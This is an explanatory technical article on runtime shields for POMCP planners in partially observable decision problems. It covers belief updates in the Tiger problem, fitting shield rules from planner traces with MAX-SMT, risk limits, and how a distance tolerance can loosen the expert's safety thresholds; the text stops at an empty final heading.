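# Runtime shields for POMDP planners: how they block actions and what they do to return

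## The planner, its beliefs and what a shield adds

A runtime shield is software that checks the actions available to an automated planner and blocks those that fail. Planners need these checks most when they act under uncertainty, such as when a robot crosses a warehouse without knowing which aisles are cluttered. Many of these planners compare actions by simulating a random sample of possible futures, and the sample is sometimes misleading. A shield lets a designer rule out certain mistakes without rewriting the planner. Since 2021, several research groups have added shields to POMCP (Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning), a widely used planner, and measured the effect on safety and reward.

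### Acting on a belief

The standard model for such decisions is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It is a tuple (S, A, O, T, R, Z, γ), in the notation of *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) with a discount factor added. S is the set of states the world can be in, A the set of actions and O the set of observations. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. R(s, a) is the reward for taking a in s. Z(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o after a leads to s′. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

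A small example makes these symbols concrete. In 2021 Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, in *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning*, tried out their shield on Tiger, a standard test problem. One of two closed doors hides a treasure and the other a tiger. Opening the treasure's door earns +10; opening the tiger's door earns −100. The agent can also listen, for a reward of −1, and with probability 0.85 it hears the roar from the correct side. The run ends when a door opens. (The formal model that Mazzi (2022), in *Rule-Based Policy Interpretation and Shielding for Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning*, sets out places the tiger at random again after an opening, which changes nothing up to that point.)

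Since the agent cannot see the tiger, it has to act on a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states given everything it has done and observed so far. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one:

b′(s′) = Z(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / (the same expression summed over all s′).

In Tiger, listening does not move anything, so only Z changes the belief. The agent starts with a belief of 0.5 for each door. If it hears a roar on the left, the belief that the tiger is on the left becomes 0.85 · 0.5 / (0.85 · 0.5 + 0.15 · 0.5) = 0.85. A second roar on the left raises it to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97. If the second roar comes from the right instead, it cancels the first and the belief returns to 0.5.

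If the treasure is behind the right-hand door with probability p, opening that door earns 10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100 on average. This is −45 at the start, −6.5 after one roar and about +6.7 after two agreeing roars, when p is 0.97. The break-even point is near p = 0.91. At 0.97, however, it is slightly better to wait for a third agreeing roar, because one more listen has an expected return of about 7.2 with Mazzi's discount factor of 0.95 and the best choices afterwards.

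The return is the discounted sum of the rewards in one run, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. An agent that listens twice and then finds the treasure has a return of −1 − 0.95 + 0.9025 · 10, or about 7.1. If it finds the tiger instead, the return is about −92.2. A planner tries to maximise the expected return. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every belief.

### One decision in POMCP

The belief can be updated exactly by hand when there are two states, but not in larger problems. *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (Silver and Veness, 2010) introduced POMCP and applied it to a version of PacMan with about 10⁵⁶ states. To handle problems this large, POMCP approximates the belief with particles. Each particle is one sampled state, and the share of particles in a given state estimates that state's probability. POMCP also needs a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and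 returns a sampled next state, observation and reward.

Suppose the agent in Tiger has heard one roar on the left, so that about 85% of its particles have the tiger there. POMCP then goes through these steps to choose the next action:

1. It draws one particle at random and treats that state as the truth for the length of one simulation.
2. It descends a search tree whose nodes are histories, that is, sequences of actions and observations. At a history h it takes the action a with the highest value of V(ha) + c·sqrt(log N(h)/N(ha)). Here V(ha) is the average return of the earlier simulations that took a after h, N(h) is the number of visits to h, and N(ha) is the number of those visits in which the search took a. The simulator supplies the next state and observation, and with them the next node.
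3. On reaching a history that is not yet in the tree, it adds a node and finishes the simulation with a rollout, a run of actions from some simple policy, often uniformly random. The rollout stops at the end of the run or once discounting has made any further reward negligible.
4. It backs up the result. Every history and action on the path gets one more visit, and its value moves towards the new return R by (R − V)/N, which keeps V equal to the average.
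5. When the time or the number of simulations runs out, the agent executes the action with the highest V at the root. The square-root term plays no part in this final choice.
6. The agent receives a real observation. The node for that action and observation becomes the new root, POMCP discards the other branches, and the new belief consists of particles whose simulated observation matched the real one.

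The last step approximates Bayes' rule by counting particles. In Tiger, for example, the planner might start with 1,000 particles, 500 for each side, and the agent might listen and hear a roar on the left. The simulator produces that roar for about 425 of the particles with the tiger on the left and 75 of those with it on the right. The planner keeps these 500, and 85% of them have the tiger on the left. With fewer particles the approximation is rougher, and a possible but rare state can lose all its particles, so that simulations no longer start from it. Silver and Veness counter this by adding noise to existing particles to create new ones.

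The constant c in step 2 controls how much the search explores. At c = 0 the search always follows the action that looks best so far. A larger c gives more weight to the second term, which is high for actions the search has rarely tried. Silver and Veness prove that, given the true belief and a "suitable choice of c", the values in the tree converge to the optimal ones as the number of visits grows.

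### Why a good planner sometimes chooses badly

That guarantee applies only as the number of simulations approaches infinity, but a robot has to act after a limited number. Mazzi and his co-authors study two ordinary ways for a POMCP agent to go wrong, both caused by settings that an engineer chooses by hand.

One is a value of c that is too low. In the rule-based shielding work, c is called the reward range because it should equal the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards. For Tiger, with rewards from −100 to 10, the correct value is 110. Mazzi and colleagues explain that with a smaller value, the search can settle on an action that only looks best and stop trying the others.

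An example with invented but plausible numbers shows how. Suppose the belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.85, and the search has run 100 simulations. It tried "open right" 98 times, with an average return close to the true value of −6.5. It tried "listen" once, and the random rollout that followed opened the tiger's door, for a return of −1 − 95 = −96. It also tried "open left" once and got −100. At c = 110 the formula gives "listen" a score of about 140 and "open right" about 17, so the search tries listening again and soon corrects the unlucky first estimate. At c = 40 the scores are about −10 and +2, so the search keeps choosing "open right". It eventually tries "listen" again because log N(h) keeps growing, but in this example that takes nearly 300 simulations in total. Nodes deeper in the tree may never get that many.

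This fault is awkward because it does not produce the same mistake each time. Whether the agent errs depends on which simulations happened to come early, so it may act well in most runs and open a door far too soon in a few. Designers tune c by hand because finding the right value automatically would mean considering every possible state of the problem.

The other cause is too few simulations. At the same belief of 0.85, the probability that ten simulations of "open right" all miss the tiger is 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.20. When that happens, the planner estimates the value of opening as +10, when the true value is −6.5. With a hundred simulations, this almost never happens, but Mazzi and colleagues point out that time limits and weak on-board computers can keep the number of simulations low. They describe this as the usual way for a planner that is good on average to misjudge the risk of a particular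 action. An inaccurate model of the environment has a similar effect, which more simulations can't correct.

An engineer cannot read through a POMCP policy beforehand and correct it, because POMCP never produces a complete one. A full policy would need an action for every belief, and there are infinitely many beliefs even in Tiger, where the belief can in principle be any number between 0 and 1. Exact methods exist for small problems, and Mazzi and colleagues used one to compute an optimal policy for Tiger as a standard of comparison. For POMDPs in general, computing an optimal policy is PSPACE-hard over a finite horizon (in practice, out of reach for large problems) and undecidable over an infinite one. POMCP instead works out an action only for the current belief and then discards most of the search tree, so the policy is, as Mazzi and colleagues write, "never fully computed or stored".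 Engineers can record and study past runs, but these cover only the beliefs the agent happened to reach, and a new search at one of those beliefs may give a different result.

### What a shield is

If the planner chooses each action only at the moment of acting, the shield has to check it then. *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs* (Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný, 2023) defines a shield as a function σ that takes a history h and an action a and returns 1 if the action is allowed and 0 if it is not. A policy conforms to the shield if it never selects a disallowed action. Sheng and colleagues define a shield equivalently as a function from a belief to a set of allowed actions. Both definitions use the agent's information rather than the true state, which neither the shield nor the planner can observe.

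For Tiger, a simple shield might allow the agent to open a door only if it is at least 91% sure that the treasure is behind it. At the initial belief of 0.5, and at 0.85, the shield allows only "listen". After two roars on the left, it blocks only "open left", so the planner can choose between "listen" and "open right". The calculation above favours listening once more.

Knowing which actions belong in the set is the hard part. Some shields use rule templates, where an expert writes the form of a rule and its thresholds are set using data from past runs. Others use winning regions, which are sets of safe situations computed in advance from a model of the environment.

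It also matters whether the shield acts before or after the agent chooses an action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) described both arrangements for agents that learn by trial and error in fully observable environments. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield checks the action the agent has chosen and, if it is unsafe, substitutes a safe one. Later work, such as *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), uses the terms pre-shielding and post-shielding.

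Both kinds of shield must look ahead. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a water tank holds 100 litres, its valve can let in up to 2 litres a second, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it has opened. The shield has to forbid opening the valve at any level above 93 litres, because by the time an overflow is about to happen, no permitted action can prevent it. Alshiekh and colleagues also ask that a shield interfere as little as possible, forbidding an action only if it could endanger safety according to the model used to compute the shield.

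Preemptive and post-posed shields can share the same safety check. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) builds a post-posed shield by taking one action from the set that a preemptive shield would return. A post-posed shield is practical because it works with an agent whose policy is already fixed, and the agent needs no information about the shield. However, the basic construction of Alshiekh and colleagues replaces an unsafe action with an arbitrary safe one, which may be a poor choice. They suggest that the agent rank its preferred actions so that the shield can take the first safe one.

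POMCP could supply such a ranking from the values at the root of its tree, but the ranking might be weak. In the example with c = 40, the search used 98 of its 100 simulations on "open right". If a post-posed shield then blocks that action, the value of any replacement is estimated from only one or two simulations. This does no harm when "listen" is the only action left, but it easily could when five or six legal actions remain. A preemptive shield removes the bad action before the search begins, so all the simulations go to comparing actions the agent is allowed to take. Mazzi's rule-based shield for POMCP is preemptive.

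Even a shield that works exactly as designed leaves some danger. At a belief of 0.97, the Tiger shield lets the agent open the door, and the tiger is behind it in about three cases out of a hundred. A shield that required certainty would never let the agent open a door, because no number of roars brings the belief to exactly 1. Evaluating a shield therefore means finding out what it prevents and how far that depends on its rules, its model and the particles it reads. It also means measuring the effect on return, because each blocked action either avoids a mistake or loses an opportunity.

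## Learning a shield's rules from expert expectations and past runs

The 91% threshold in the Tiger shield came from a short calculation with two states and known rewards. In a larger problem nobody can do that calculation, but an expert often knows what form the rule should take. For example, a warehouse robot should drive fast only when there is a fairly high probability that the aisle is clear. In the shields built by Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, the expert writes the rule but leaves its numbers open, and a solver finds the numbers that best match the planner's actions in past runs.

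Mazzi and colleagues call the method XPOMCP, for "explainable POMCP". It first appeared in 2021 as a way to audit past runs, and they turned it into a shield later that year. *Risk-aware shielding of Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning policies* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2023) added explicit limits on risk.

### Templates with open thresholds

A rule template links an action to a condition on the belief. In Tiger, let R be the probability that the treasure is behind the right-hand door and L the probability that it is behind the left-hand one. The template then has three rules:

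- Listen if and only if R ≤ x₁ and L ≤ x₂.
- Open the right-hand door if and only if R ≥ x₃.
- Open the left-hand door if and only if L ≥ x₄.

The four x's are the open thresholds. The expert can also add hard requirements that the finished rule must meet regardless of the past runs. Here they are x₁ = x₂, x₃ = x₄ and x₃ > 0.9. The two equations reflect the problem's symmetry. The inequality is a safety requirement that the agent must be more than 90% sure the treasure is behind a door before opening it.

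A template does not have to cover every action, and a rule can allow an action under certain conditions without requiring it. Mazzi uses such a rule in rocksample, a test problem in which a robot on a grid examines rocks with a noisy sensor and collects the valuable ones. Under his rule, the robot may check a rock only if certain conditions hold. The rule can't require a check whenever they hold, because several rocks may qualify at once and the robot can check only one at a time.

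The other input is a trace that records, for each step, the belief (a count of particles in each state) and the action POMCP chose. It can also include facts the agent observes directly, such as its position.

### Fitting the thresholds

The fitting step uses a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which determines whether any choice of values makes a logical formula true when the formula also contains statements from a theory such as arithmetic. For instance, "(q or x > 2) and x < 0" is satisfiable with q true and x = −1. In a typical solver, as Mazzi describes it, one part treats "x > 2" and "x < 0" as plain symbols and assigns true or false to each. An arithmetic part then searches for numbers that fit. If both symbols are assigned true, no number fits, so the arithmetic part adds a clause forbidding that combination and the search continues.

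POMCP sometimes acts differently at nearly the same belief, so usually no thresholds fit every step of a real trace, and an ordinary SMT solver would only report that the problem has no solution. Mazzi and his co-authors therefore use MAX-SMT, in which the solver must satisfy every hard clause and satisfies as many soft clauses as it can.

The synthesis algorithm works as follows:

1. It enters the expert's requirements as hard clauses, along with the condition that every threshold that stands for a probability lies between 0 and 1.
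2. For each step of the trace and each action rule, it puts the recorded belief into the rule. What remains is a condition on the thresholds. If the planner took some other action at that step, the algorithm negates the condition.
3. It attaches a dummy literal to each condition, forming the clause "dummy or condition". The dummy is a true-or-false variable with no other role. Setting it to true satisfies the clause even if the condition fails, but adds 1 to the total cost.
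4. The solver looks for thresholds with the lowest total cost, that is, with the fewest violated conditions.
5. Several sets of thresholds usually share that lowest cost. Among these, the solver picks the one closest to the beliefs in the trace.

Two steps from a Tiger trace show what the clauses look like. Suppose the planner opened the right-hand door at R = 0.97. The rule for that action requires x₃ ≤ 0.97. The planner did not listen, so the listening condition must fail, so x₁ < 0.97. It did not open the left-hand door either, so x₄ > 0.03. At another step the planner listened at R = 0.85, which requires x₁ ≥ 0.85, x₃ > 0.85 and x₄ > 0.15. All of these conditions can hold together.

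In the third step, the planner mistakenly opened the right-hand door at R = 0.85. The clause for this step requires x₃ ≤ 0.85, which contradicts the hard requirement x₃ > 0.9, so the clause can be satisfied only by setting its dummy variable to true and accepting the penalty.

With only these three steps, every x₃ above 0.9 and up to 0.97 has the same cost. The algorithm finishes by setting x₃ to 0.97, the belief at which the planner opened the door. This is the cautious choice because the trace contains no acceptable opening at a lower confidence.

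MAX-SMT is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every instance. The instances here were manageable, partly because the solver can drop many steps whose beliefs are nearly the same. Mazzi and colleagues report that POMCP took 158 seconds on average to produce a Tiger trace of 1,000 runs, and that XPOMCP analysed it in less than 15 seconds.

### The rule learned from a faulty Tiger planner

To see how the method copes with a bad teacher, Mazzi and colleagues lowered the exploration constant c from its correct value of 110 to 40. At that setting, about 24% of the planner's decisions in Tiger were wrong, judged against an exact optimal policy. One trace from this planner had 2,659 steps, which makes 7,977 clauses for the three rules. The solver returned this rule:

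- Listen if and only if R ≤ 0.847 and L ≤ 0.847.
- Open the right-hand door if and only if R ≥ 0.966.
- Open the left-hand door if and only if L ≥ 0.966.

The rule leaves a gap between 0.847 and 0.966. A second agreeing roar moves the belief across the gap, so the trace does not show what the planner would do in the middle of it.

The upper threshold corresponds to two agreeing roars. In the earlier calculation, where the run ended when a door opened, it was better to listen for a third. But if the agent keeps playing indefinitely, as Mazzi's formal model allows, opening a door at a belief of 0.97 is worth about 25.1 and listening once more is worth about 24.4, so two roars are enough.

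About 60% of the steps (1,601 of 2,659) satisfy the rule, and most of the 1,058 that break it are the planner's own errors. Of these, 637 miss the rule by more than a set tolerance, and they are exactly the decisions that are wrong under the optimal policy. The other 421 are correct decisions that miss the rule narrowly. They are probably steps where the planner listened after one roar, because counting particles gives a belief near 0.85 but rarely exactly 0.85, and so often slightly above 0.847.

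A comparison with Isolation Forest, a standard algorithm that flags rare data points as anomalies, shows how much the expert's template helps. Isolation Forest receives no template. Mazzi and colleagues measured how well each method found wrong decisions using the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of errors found and has a maximum of 1. On traces with c = 40, XPOMCP averaged 0.98 and Isolation Forest 0.44. A quarter of the decisions in these traces were wrong, which made errors too common for Isolation Forest to detect reliably. XPOMCP took 13 seconds per trace, while Isolation Forest took less than one.

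### Why a trace with mistakes can still give a good rule

The solver counts violations, so correct decisions outweigh scattered mistakes at similar beliefs. In an invented trace for the rule on opening the right-hand door, the planner listens 20 times at R = 0.85, opens the door 10 times at 0.97, and opens it prematurely 6 times at 0.85. A threshold of 0.97 violates 6 conditions, one for each premature opening. A threshold of 0.85 violates 20, because the rule would require opening the door at every step where the planner listened. The solver chooses 0.97, and would do so even without the expert's requirement.

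With 30 premature openings, a threshold of 0.97 now has a penalty of 30, while 0.85 still has a penalty of 20. Without the hard requirement x₃ > 0.9, the solver would choose 0.85 and build the mistake into the rule.

The same effect appears in real traces from Rocksample. Under the rule template, the robot collects a rock if and only if it believes with probability at least u that the rock is valuable. In Mazzi's thesis, the solver could set u to any value. With 2¹⁶ or more simulations per decision, u was between 0.82 and 0.84. With 2¹² simulations, the planner often collected rocks too readily, and u fell to 0.62. The 2023 paper by Mazzi and colleagues added the hard requirement u ≥ 0.8. This left the thresholds for 2¹⁶ or more simulations unchanged but raised the threshold for 2¹² simulations to 0.800. The number of unsafe collections the rule exposed rose from 58 to 135.

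A fitted value of 0.800 equals the expert's limit, so the trace no longer determines the threshold. For a badly tuned planner, the shield's safety depends on that limit. Fitting to the trace can raise the threshold above it when the planner's behaviour supports a stricter value.

### Risk limits and a gap in the 5% rule

Because a confidence threshold does not directly measure how dangerous an action is, Mazzi and colleagues define an action's risk as the probability that it leads from the current belief to an undesired state, such as a collision. They add a limit on this risk to the hard requirements and call the result a risk-aware rule.

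Their main example is a speed-control problem. A robot follows a path of eight segments, and each segment is clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed. The robot can't see which, but it gets a noisy obstacle reading after each move and chooses one of three speeds. Driving faster earns more reward, and a collision costs 100. At full speed the collision probability is 0.028 in a clear segment, 0.11 in a lightly obstructed one and 0.25 in a heavily obstructed one. If p0, p1 and p2 are the robot's beliefs in these three possibilities, the risk of full speed is

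r = 0.028·p0 + 0.11·p1 + 0.25·p2.

The template allows full speed if and only if p0 ≥ x₁ or p2 ≤ x₂, meaning the robot is confident that the segment is clear or that it is not heavily obstructed. The hard requirement is that the risk formula gives a result below 0.05 when applied to the belief formed from the thresholds, (x₁, 1 − x₁ − x₂, x₂).

The solver returned the rule "p0 ≥ 0.910 or p2 ≤ 0.011" from a trace of 100 runs with c = 90, slightly below the correct value of 103. Of the 3,500 decisions in the trace, 33 broke this rule, four of them by enough to count as unexpected. In one of those four, the robot went to full speed at the belief (0.335, 0.331, 0.334), when it knew almost nothing about the segment.

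Mazzi and colleagues put the worst-case collision risk at 0.033, with p0 as low and p2 as high as possible. But the hard requirement tests only one belief, (0.910, 0.079, 0.011), where both conditions only just hold. The template joins the conditions with "or", so a belief can satisfy the rule by meeting one condition even if it fails the other completely.

Consider the belief (0, 0.989, 0.011), at which the robot is almost certain that the segment is lightly obstructed. Here p2 is 0.011, so the rule allows full speed. The printed formula gives a risk of 0.11 · 0.989 + 0.25 · 0.011, or about 0.112. That is more than twice the limit. The paper does not report this figure, but it follows directly from the published rule and formula, and the same calculation works for the rules learned at other values of c:

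| c | Full speed allowed if | Published risk | Risk at the tested belief, from the printed formula | Highest risk the rule allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 103 | p0 ≥ 0.911 or p2 ≤ 0.007 | 3.1% | 3.6% | 11.1% |
| 90 | p0 ≥ 0.910 or p2 ≤ 0.011 | 3.3% | 3.7% | 11.2% |
| 70 | p0 ≥ 0.898 or p2 ≤ 0.027 | 3.6% | 4.0% | 11.4% |
| 50 | p0 ≥ 0.828 or p2 ≤ 0.070 | 4.6% | 5.2% | 12.0% |

The third and fourth columns should agree but do not. The published risks fit a coefficient of 0.056 for lightly obstructed segments to within 0.1 percentage points. The collision table in Mazzi's thesis lists 0.056 for medium speed and 0.11 for full speed, and the printed formula also uses 0.11. With 0.11, the rule for c = 50 exceeds the limit even at the one belief the requirement tests. With 0.056, the belief (0, 0.989, 0.011) would still carry a risk of 5.8%.

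Stricter thresholds would not solve the problem. Even at x₂ = 0, a robot that is certain that a segment is lightly obstructed satisfies p2 ≤ 0 and may drive at full speed with a collision risk of 11%. The expert would have to change the template. Replacing "or" with "and" would make the tested belief the true worst case. The rule could instead calculate r for the current belief and allow full speed only when r is below 0.05. The template language permits this because rules can contain arithmetic functions of the belief.

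The robot may seldom reach a belief where the gap matters. Its sensor reports an obstacle with probability 0.79 in a lightly obstructed segment and 0.86 in a heavily obstructed one, so it can hardly tell the two apart. One belief in Mazzi's thesis, from a slightly different map, is (0.801, 0.190, 0.009). It would satisfy the rule for c = 90 with a risk of 4.6%, just inside the limit. Still, a hard requirement should hold at every belief, and this one doesn't. The Tiger requirement is sounder in this respect because opening a door depends on a single threshold, so x₃ > 0.9 ensures that the rule prescribes opening only when the risk is below 10%.

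### When the template is wrong or the trace is short

The solver only fits thresholds to the rule template that the expert supplies, so if the template is wrong, even the best thresholds will give a bad rule. Mazzi and colleagues describe an expert who mistakenly writes that the robot should drive fast only when it is confident that the segment is very hard to navigate. XPOMCP then reports many unexpected decisions. In the most severe, the robot drove fast when it was 99% sure that the segment was uncluttered, which makes the error in the template obvious.

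A faulty planner also produces unexpected decisions, so someone has to judge whether the planner or the expert's template is wrong. Mazzi adds that the planner may have found a strategy the expert never thought of, possibly a better one. A shield built from the expert's template would block that strategy.

The expert revises the template after examining the steps that don't fit it. In Mazzi's example, the robot controls its speed on a map with one very short stretch. The first template, with the same two conditions as above, did not fit 6 of 370 steps. Three of these were in the short stretch, where the robot drove slowly even though it was nearly certain that the way was clear. The reward for speed depends on distance, so the robot had little to gain by hurrying there. Mazzi excluded that stretch and added a third condition that allows full speed, which requires both p0 ≥ x₃ and p1 ≥ x₄.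 The new rule did not fit only 2 steps.

He then added a rule for driving slowly, and the number of failures rose to 38. Most were steps where the planner chose medium speed although the rule called for low speed, in some cases when its belief gave each possibility a probability close to one-third. The poor fit showed that POMCP would choose medium speed with almost no information about the segment. The designer has to decide whether that is acceptable.

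Even with a suitable template, a threshold is only as precise as the nearest recorded decisions on either side of it, and ordinary runs may rarely reach beliefs close to the point where the planner's choice of action changes. *Active Generation of Logical Rules for POMCP Shielding* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2022) replaces the fixed trace with a procedure that seeks out these beliefs. This helps when traces are short, but a human still writes the template, and the procedure does not correct a wrong one.

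The active version fits two rules. The strict rule stays as close as possible to the beliefs at which the planner took the action. The loose rule extends as far as possible without including beliefs at which the planner did something else. The trace doesn't determine whether the beliefs between the two rules should be covered.

The algorithm starts with a few runs (five in the experiments), then runs the planner again in an altered simulator. After each action, the simulator checks the possible observations for one that leads to a belief between the two rules. If there is one, the simulator returns it, even if it is unlikely. The planner still chooses its own actions. The algorithm refits both rules after each run, stops when they are close enough, and keeps the strict one.

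Mazzi and colleagues tested the active method on the speed-control problem, using the four-threshold template and a stopping gap of 0.02 for each threshold. They repeated the test with ten random seeds. Ten active runs gave rules that predicted the planner's choices about as well as rules from 60 or more ordinary runs. The active method's best F1 score was 0.79, compared with 0.71 for the passive method. Most of the benefit came from x₃ and x₄, which depend on beliefs that ordinary runs seldom produce.

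Rules learned from active runs also made better shields when data were scarce. The shielded planner reached its highest average return with rules from 10 active runs, but needed 35 ordinary runs to do as well. Between 10 and 30 runs, the active rules gave returns up to 264% higher. In rocksample, Mazzi found much smaller gains of 4.5% with 10 runs and 1.7% with 15, and no gain with 20. He saw no reason to try the active method in Tiger, which is too easy for it to help.

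In these experiments, the rules came from a stronger planner, POMCP with 2¹⁵ simulations per decision, and then shielded a faster version with 2¹³. The choice of source planner matters because active generation locates that planner's decision boundary more precisely, whether or not the boundary is safe. If the source planner were badly tuned, the expert's hard requirements would be as necessary as before. Mazzi also points out that a small gap between the strict and loose rules guarantees nothing about situations the template does not describe.

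## Deciding at runtime which actions may execute

A fitted rule describes when a planner took an action in past runs. Mazzi and colleagues turn it into a shield by testing it against the agent's current belief before every new action. The test produces the set of legal actions, and POMCP then searches for the best of them.

### Building the set of legal actions

The shield stores the fitted rules, a collection of sample beliefs that satisfy each rule, and a tolerance called τ. At each real step it takes the current belief and works as follows:

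1. It starts with an empty set of legal actions and goes through the planner's actions one by one.
2. If an action has no rule, the shield adds it to the set.
3. If the action has a rule and the belief satisfies it, the shield adds the action.
4. If the belief breaks the rule, the shield measures the distance from the belief to each of the rule's sample beliefs. It adds the action if at least one of these distances is below τ.
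5. Otherwise it leaves the action out.
6. If the set is still empty after the last action, the shield puts the fallback action in it.
7. It passes the set to POMCP.

The expert chooses which actions get a rule, and the shield can block only those actions. In the speed-control problem, only full speed has a rule, so low and medium speed are always legal. In Tiger, all three actions have rules, so the shield can block any of them.

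The procedure enforces only half of an "if and only if" rule, because it blocks an action when the condition fails but does not require it when the condition holds. In a problem that Mazzi and colleagues call battery, a robot must reach its goal without running out of power between recharging stations. Their rule tells the robot to recharge if and only if it is at a station and its chance of reaching the next one is below a fitted threshold of about 0.99. They write that the shield forces the robot to recharge when the chance is too low. The printed procedure could not do that with this rule alone, because moving has no rule and so stays legal. To force a recharge, the shield would also have to block moving.

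### How far a belief lies from a rule

The shield tolerates small deviations from a rule because a short rule never captures everything that matters, and because the agent will reach beliefs that the past runs never covered. Mazzi and colleagues give the example of a rule that allows high speed when the collision risk is below 5%. The shield must not accept high speed at a risk of 40%, but it could accept it at 5.2%, since high speed may be justified by something the template leaves out.

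To measure how badly a belief breaks a rule, they use the Hellinger distance. For two beliefs P and Q over the same k states it is

H(P, Q) = (1/√2) · sqrt( (√p₁ − √q₁)² + … + (√pₖ − √qₖ)² ).

The result is 0 when the beliefs are identical and 1 when they have no possible state in common. (The papers write it as H², but the formula and the published values are for the unsquared distance.) Because of the square roots, the same change in probability gives a larger distance near certainty. Moving from a belief of 0.50 to 0.52 gives a distance of 0.014, while moving from 0.98 to 1 gives 0.10.

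A rule covers infinitely many beliefs, so the shield compares the current belief with a sample of them. Mazzi draws random beliefs and keeps those that satisfy the rule until he has 1,000. The shield uses the smallest distance to any of these as its estimate of the distance to the rule. This can overestimate the true distance, because the sample may miss the nearest point, but it can never underestimate it. For one belief that narrowly fails a rule in the speed-control problem, the published distance is 0.0105, whereas the exact distance, calculated from the published rule, is about 0.003. Sampling therefore makes the shield slightly stricter than its rules and tolerance imply.

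In their shielding experiments Mazzi and his co-authors set τ to 0.10. The rule learned from the faulty Tiger planner shows the effect. It allows the agent to open the right-hand door when its belief R that the treasure is there is at least 0.966, and to listen when neither door's probability exceeds 0.847. Suppose the agent wants to open the door after a single roar, at R = 0.85. The nearest belief that satisfies the rule is (0.966, 0.034), and the distance is

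(1/√2) · sqrt( (√0.85 − √0.966)² + (√0.15 − √0.034)² ) ≈ 0.15.

This is above 0.10, so the shield blocks the opening. At R = 0.95 the distance is only about 0.03, and the shield allows it. The same calculation for listening gives the legal actions at other beliefs. (The left-hand door is always far outside its rule here.)

| R | Distance from the listening rule | Distance from the opening rule | Legal actions |
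|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.42 | listen |
| 0.85 | 0.003 | 0.15 | listen |
| 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.07 | listen, open right |
| 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.03 | open right |
| 0.97 | 0.16 | 0 | open right |

In Tiger, the belief normally moves between 0.50, 0.85 and 0.97, and the shield allows only one action at each of these values. The learned rules therefore determine the policy, leaving POMCP nothing to choose. This is unusual, because a shield with a rule for one dangerous action, as in speed control, leaves most of the decision to the planner.

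### When the tolerance weakens a hard limit

The expert required the opening threshold in Tiger to be above 0.90, which Mazzi and colleagues describe as a safety specification that keeps the risk of failure to 10%. The solver applies this requirement to the threshold, but the shield then adds a tolerance, τ. With a threshold of 0.966 and τ = 0.10, the shield allows openings from about R = 0.897, slightly below the expert's limit. This figure follows from the distance formula, but the papers do not report it.

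A difference of 0.003 hardly matters, and in Tiger the agent almost never holds a belief near 0.90. The problem grows when the fitted threshold is close to the limit. With a threshold of 0.90, the same tolerance would let the agent open a door at R = 0.80, where it has a 20% chance of meeting the tiger. The shield would then allow the mistake it was built to stop, because a premature opening at 0.85 is only 0.05 below the threshold.

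Fitted thresholds are sometimes at the limit, like the 0.800 learned in Rocksample with 2¹² simulations. If the shield measures distance on the probability that this one rock is valuable, the robot can collect it at a confidence of about 0.68 when τ = 0.10.

Speed control has the same weakness. One condition in the rule learned at c = 90 allows full speed when the robot is at least 91% sure that the segment is clear. On its own, this condition keeps the collision risk below 5%, because the risk would be 4.8% even if the remaining 9% probability were all on "heavily obstructed". With the tolerance, 81.4% confidence is enough, and the risk can reach 6.9%.

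A smaller τ would reduce the effect. In Tiger, any value below about 0.096 keeps openings above 0.90 for the rule with threshold 0.966, but may not for a rule whose threshold is closer to the limit. It would be safer to test the expert's limit separately, with no tolerance, and use τ only for the part of the rule that came from the trace.

### The fallback action

Strict rules can block every action at some beliefs, but the agent must still act. In Tiger with no tolerance, this would happen after the first roar. The belief would then be 0.85, which is slightly too high for the listening rule and far too low for the opening rule, so no action would be legal. The shield would return the fallback action, which Mazzi and colleagues set to "listen".

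With a tolerance of τ = 0.10, the Tiger shield never needs its fallback. Listening is legal up to about R = 0.934 and opening is legal from R = 0.897, so the tolerance closes the gap between the two rules and at least one action is always legal. The speed-control shield doesn't need a fallback either, because no rule restricts two of its three actions.

The shield does not test the fallback action, so the designer has to choose one for each problem. Mazzi and colleagues expect most problems to have a suitable one, such as waiting to gather more data or taking a low-risk action with a low reward. In his thesis, Mazzi defines a fallback for each belief, which is more flexible because slowing down, for example, may be safe for a robot in an empty aisle but unsafe for one in the path of another vehicle.

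### Why the check stops at the first action

POMCP receives the legal actions and searches as usual, except that every simulation must begin with one of them. After that first action the simulations are unrestricted.

At the root of POMCP's search tree, the planner has a full set of particles, so the shield can calculate that the treasure is on the right with probability 0.85. But each simulation follows a single particle, in which the treasure is either on the right or on the left, so the shield has no probability to check against a rule such as "open only if R ≥ 0.966".

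The simulated futures can therefore contain actions that the shield would block if the agent reached that point. None of them can execute unchecked, because the shield runs again at the next real step with the updated belief. But they still affect the average returns that POMCP uses to compare the legal actions. Mazzi and colleagues left shielding beyond the first action to future work, and Sheng and colleagues later extended the check to simulated steps.

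Checking only the first action also limits the computation the shield adds. The belief does not change while POMCP is simulating, so one check per real step is enough. Testing a rule takes a fixed amount of time, and the time for the distance calculation grows in proportion to the number of sample beliefs. In speed control, the average times with and without the shield differed by about 1% at most. In Rocksample, Mazzi and colleagues recorded times 8% to 20% longer with the shield.

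### How well the distance picks out mistakes

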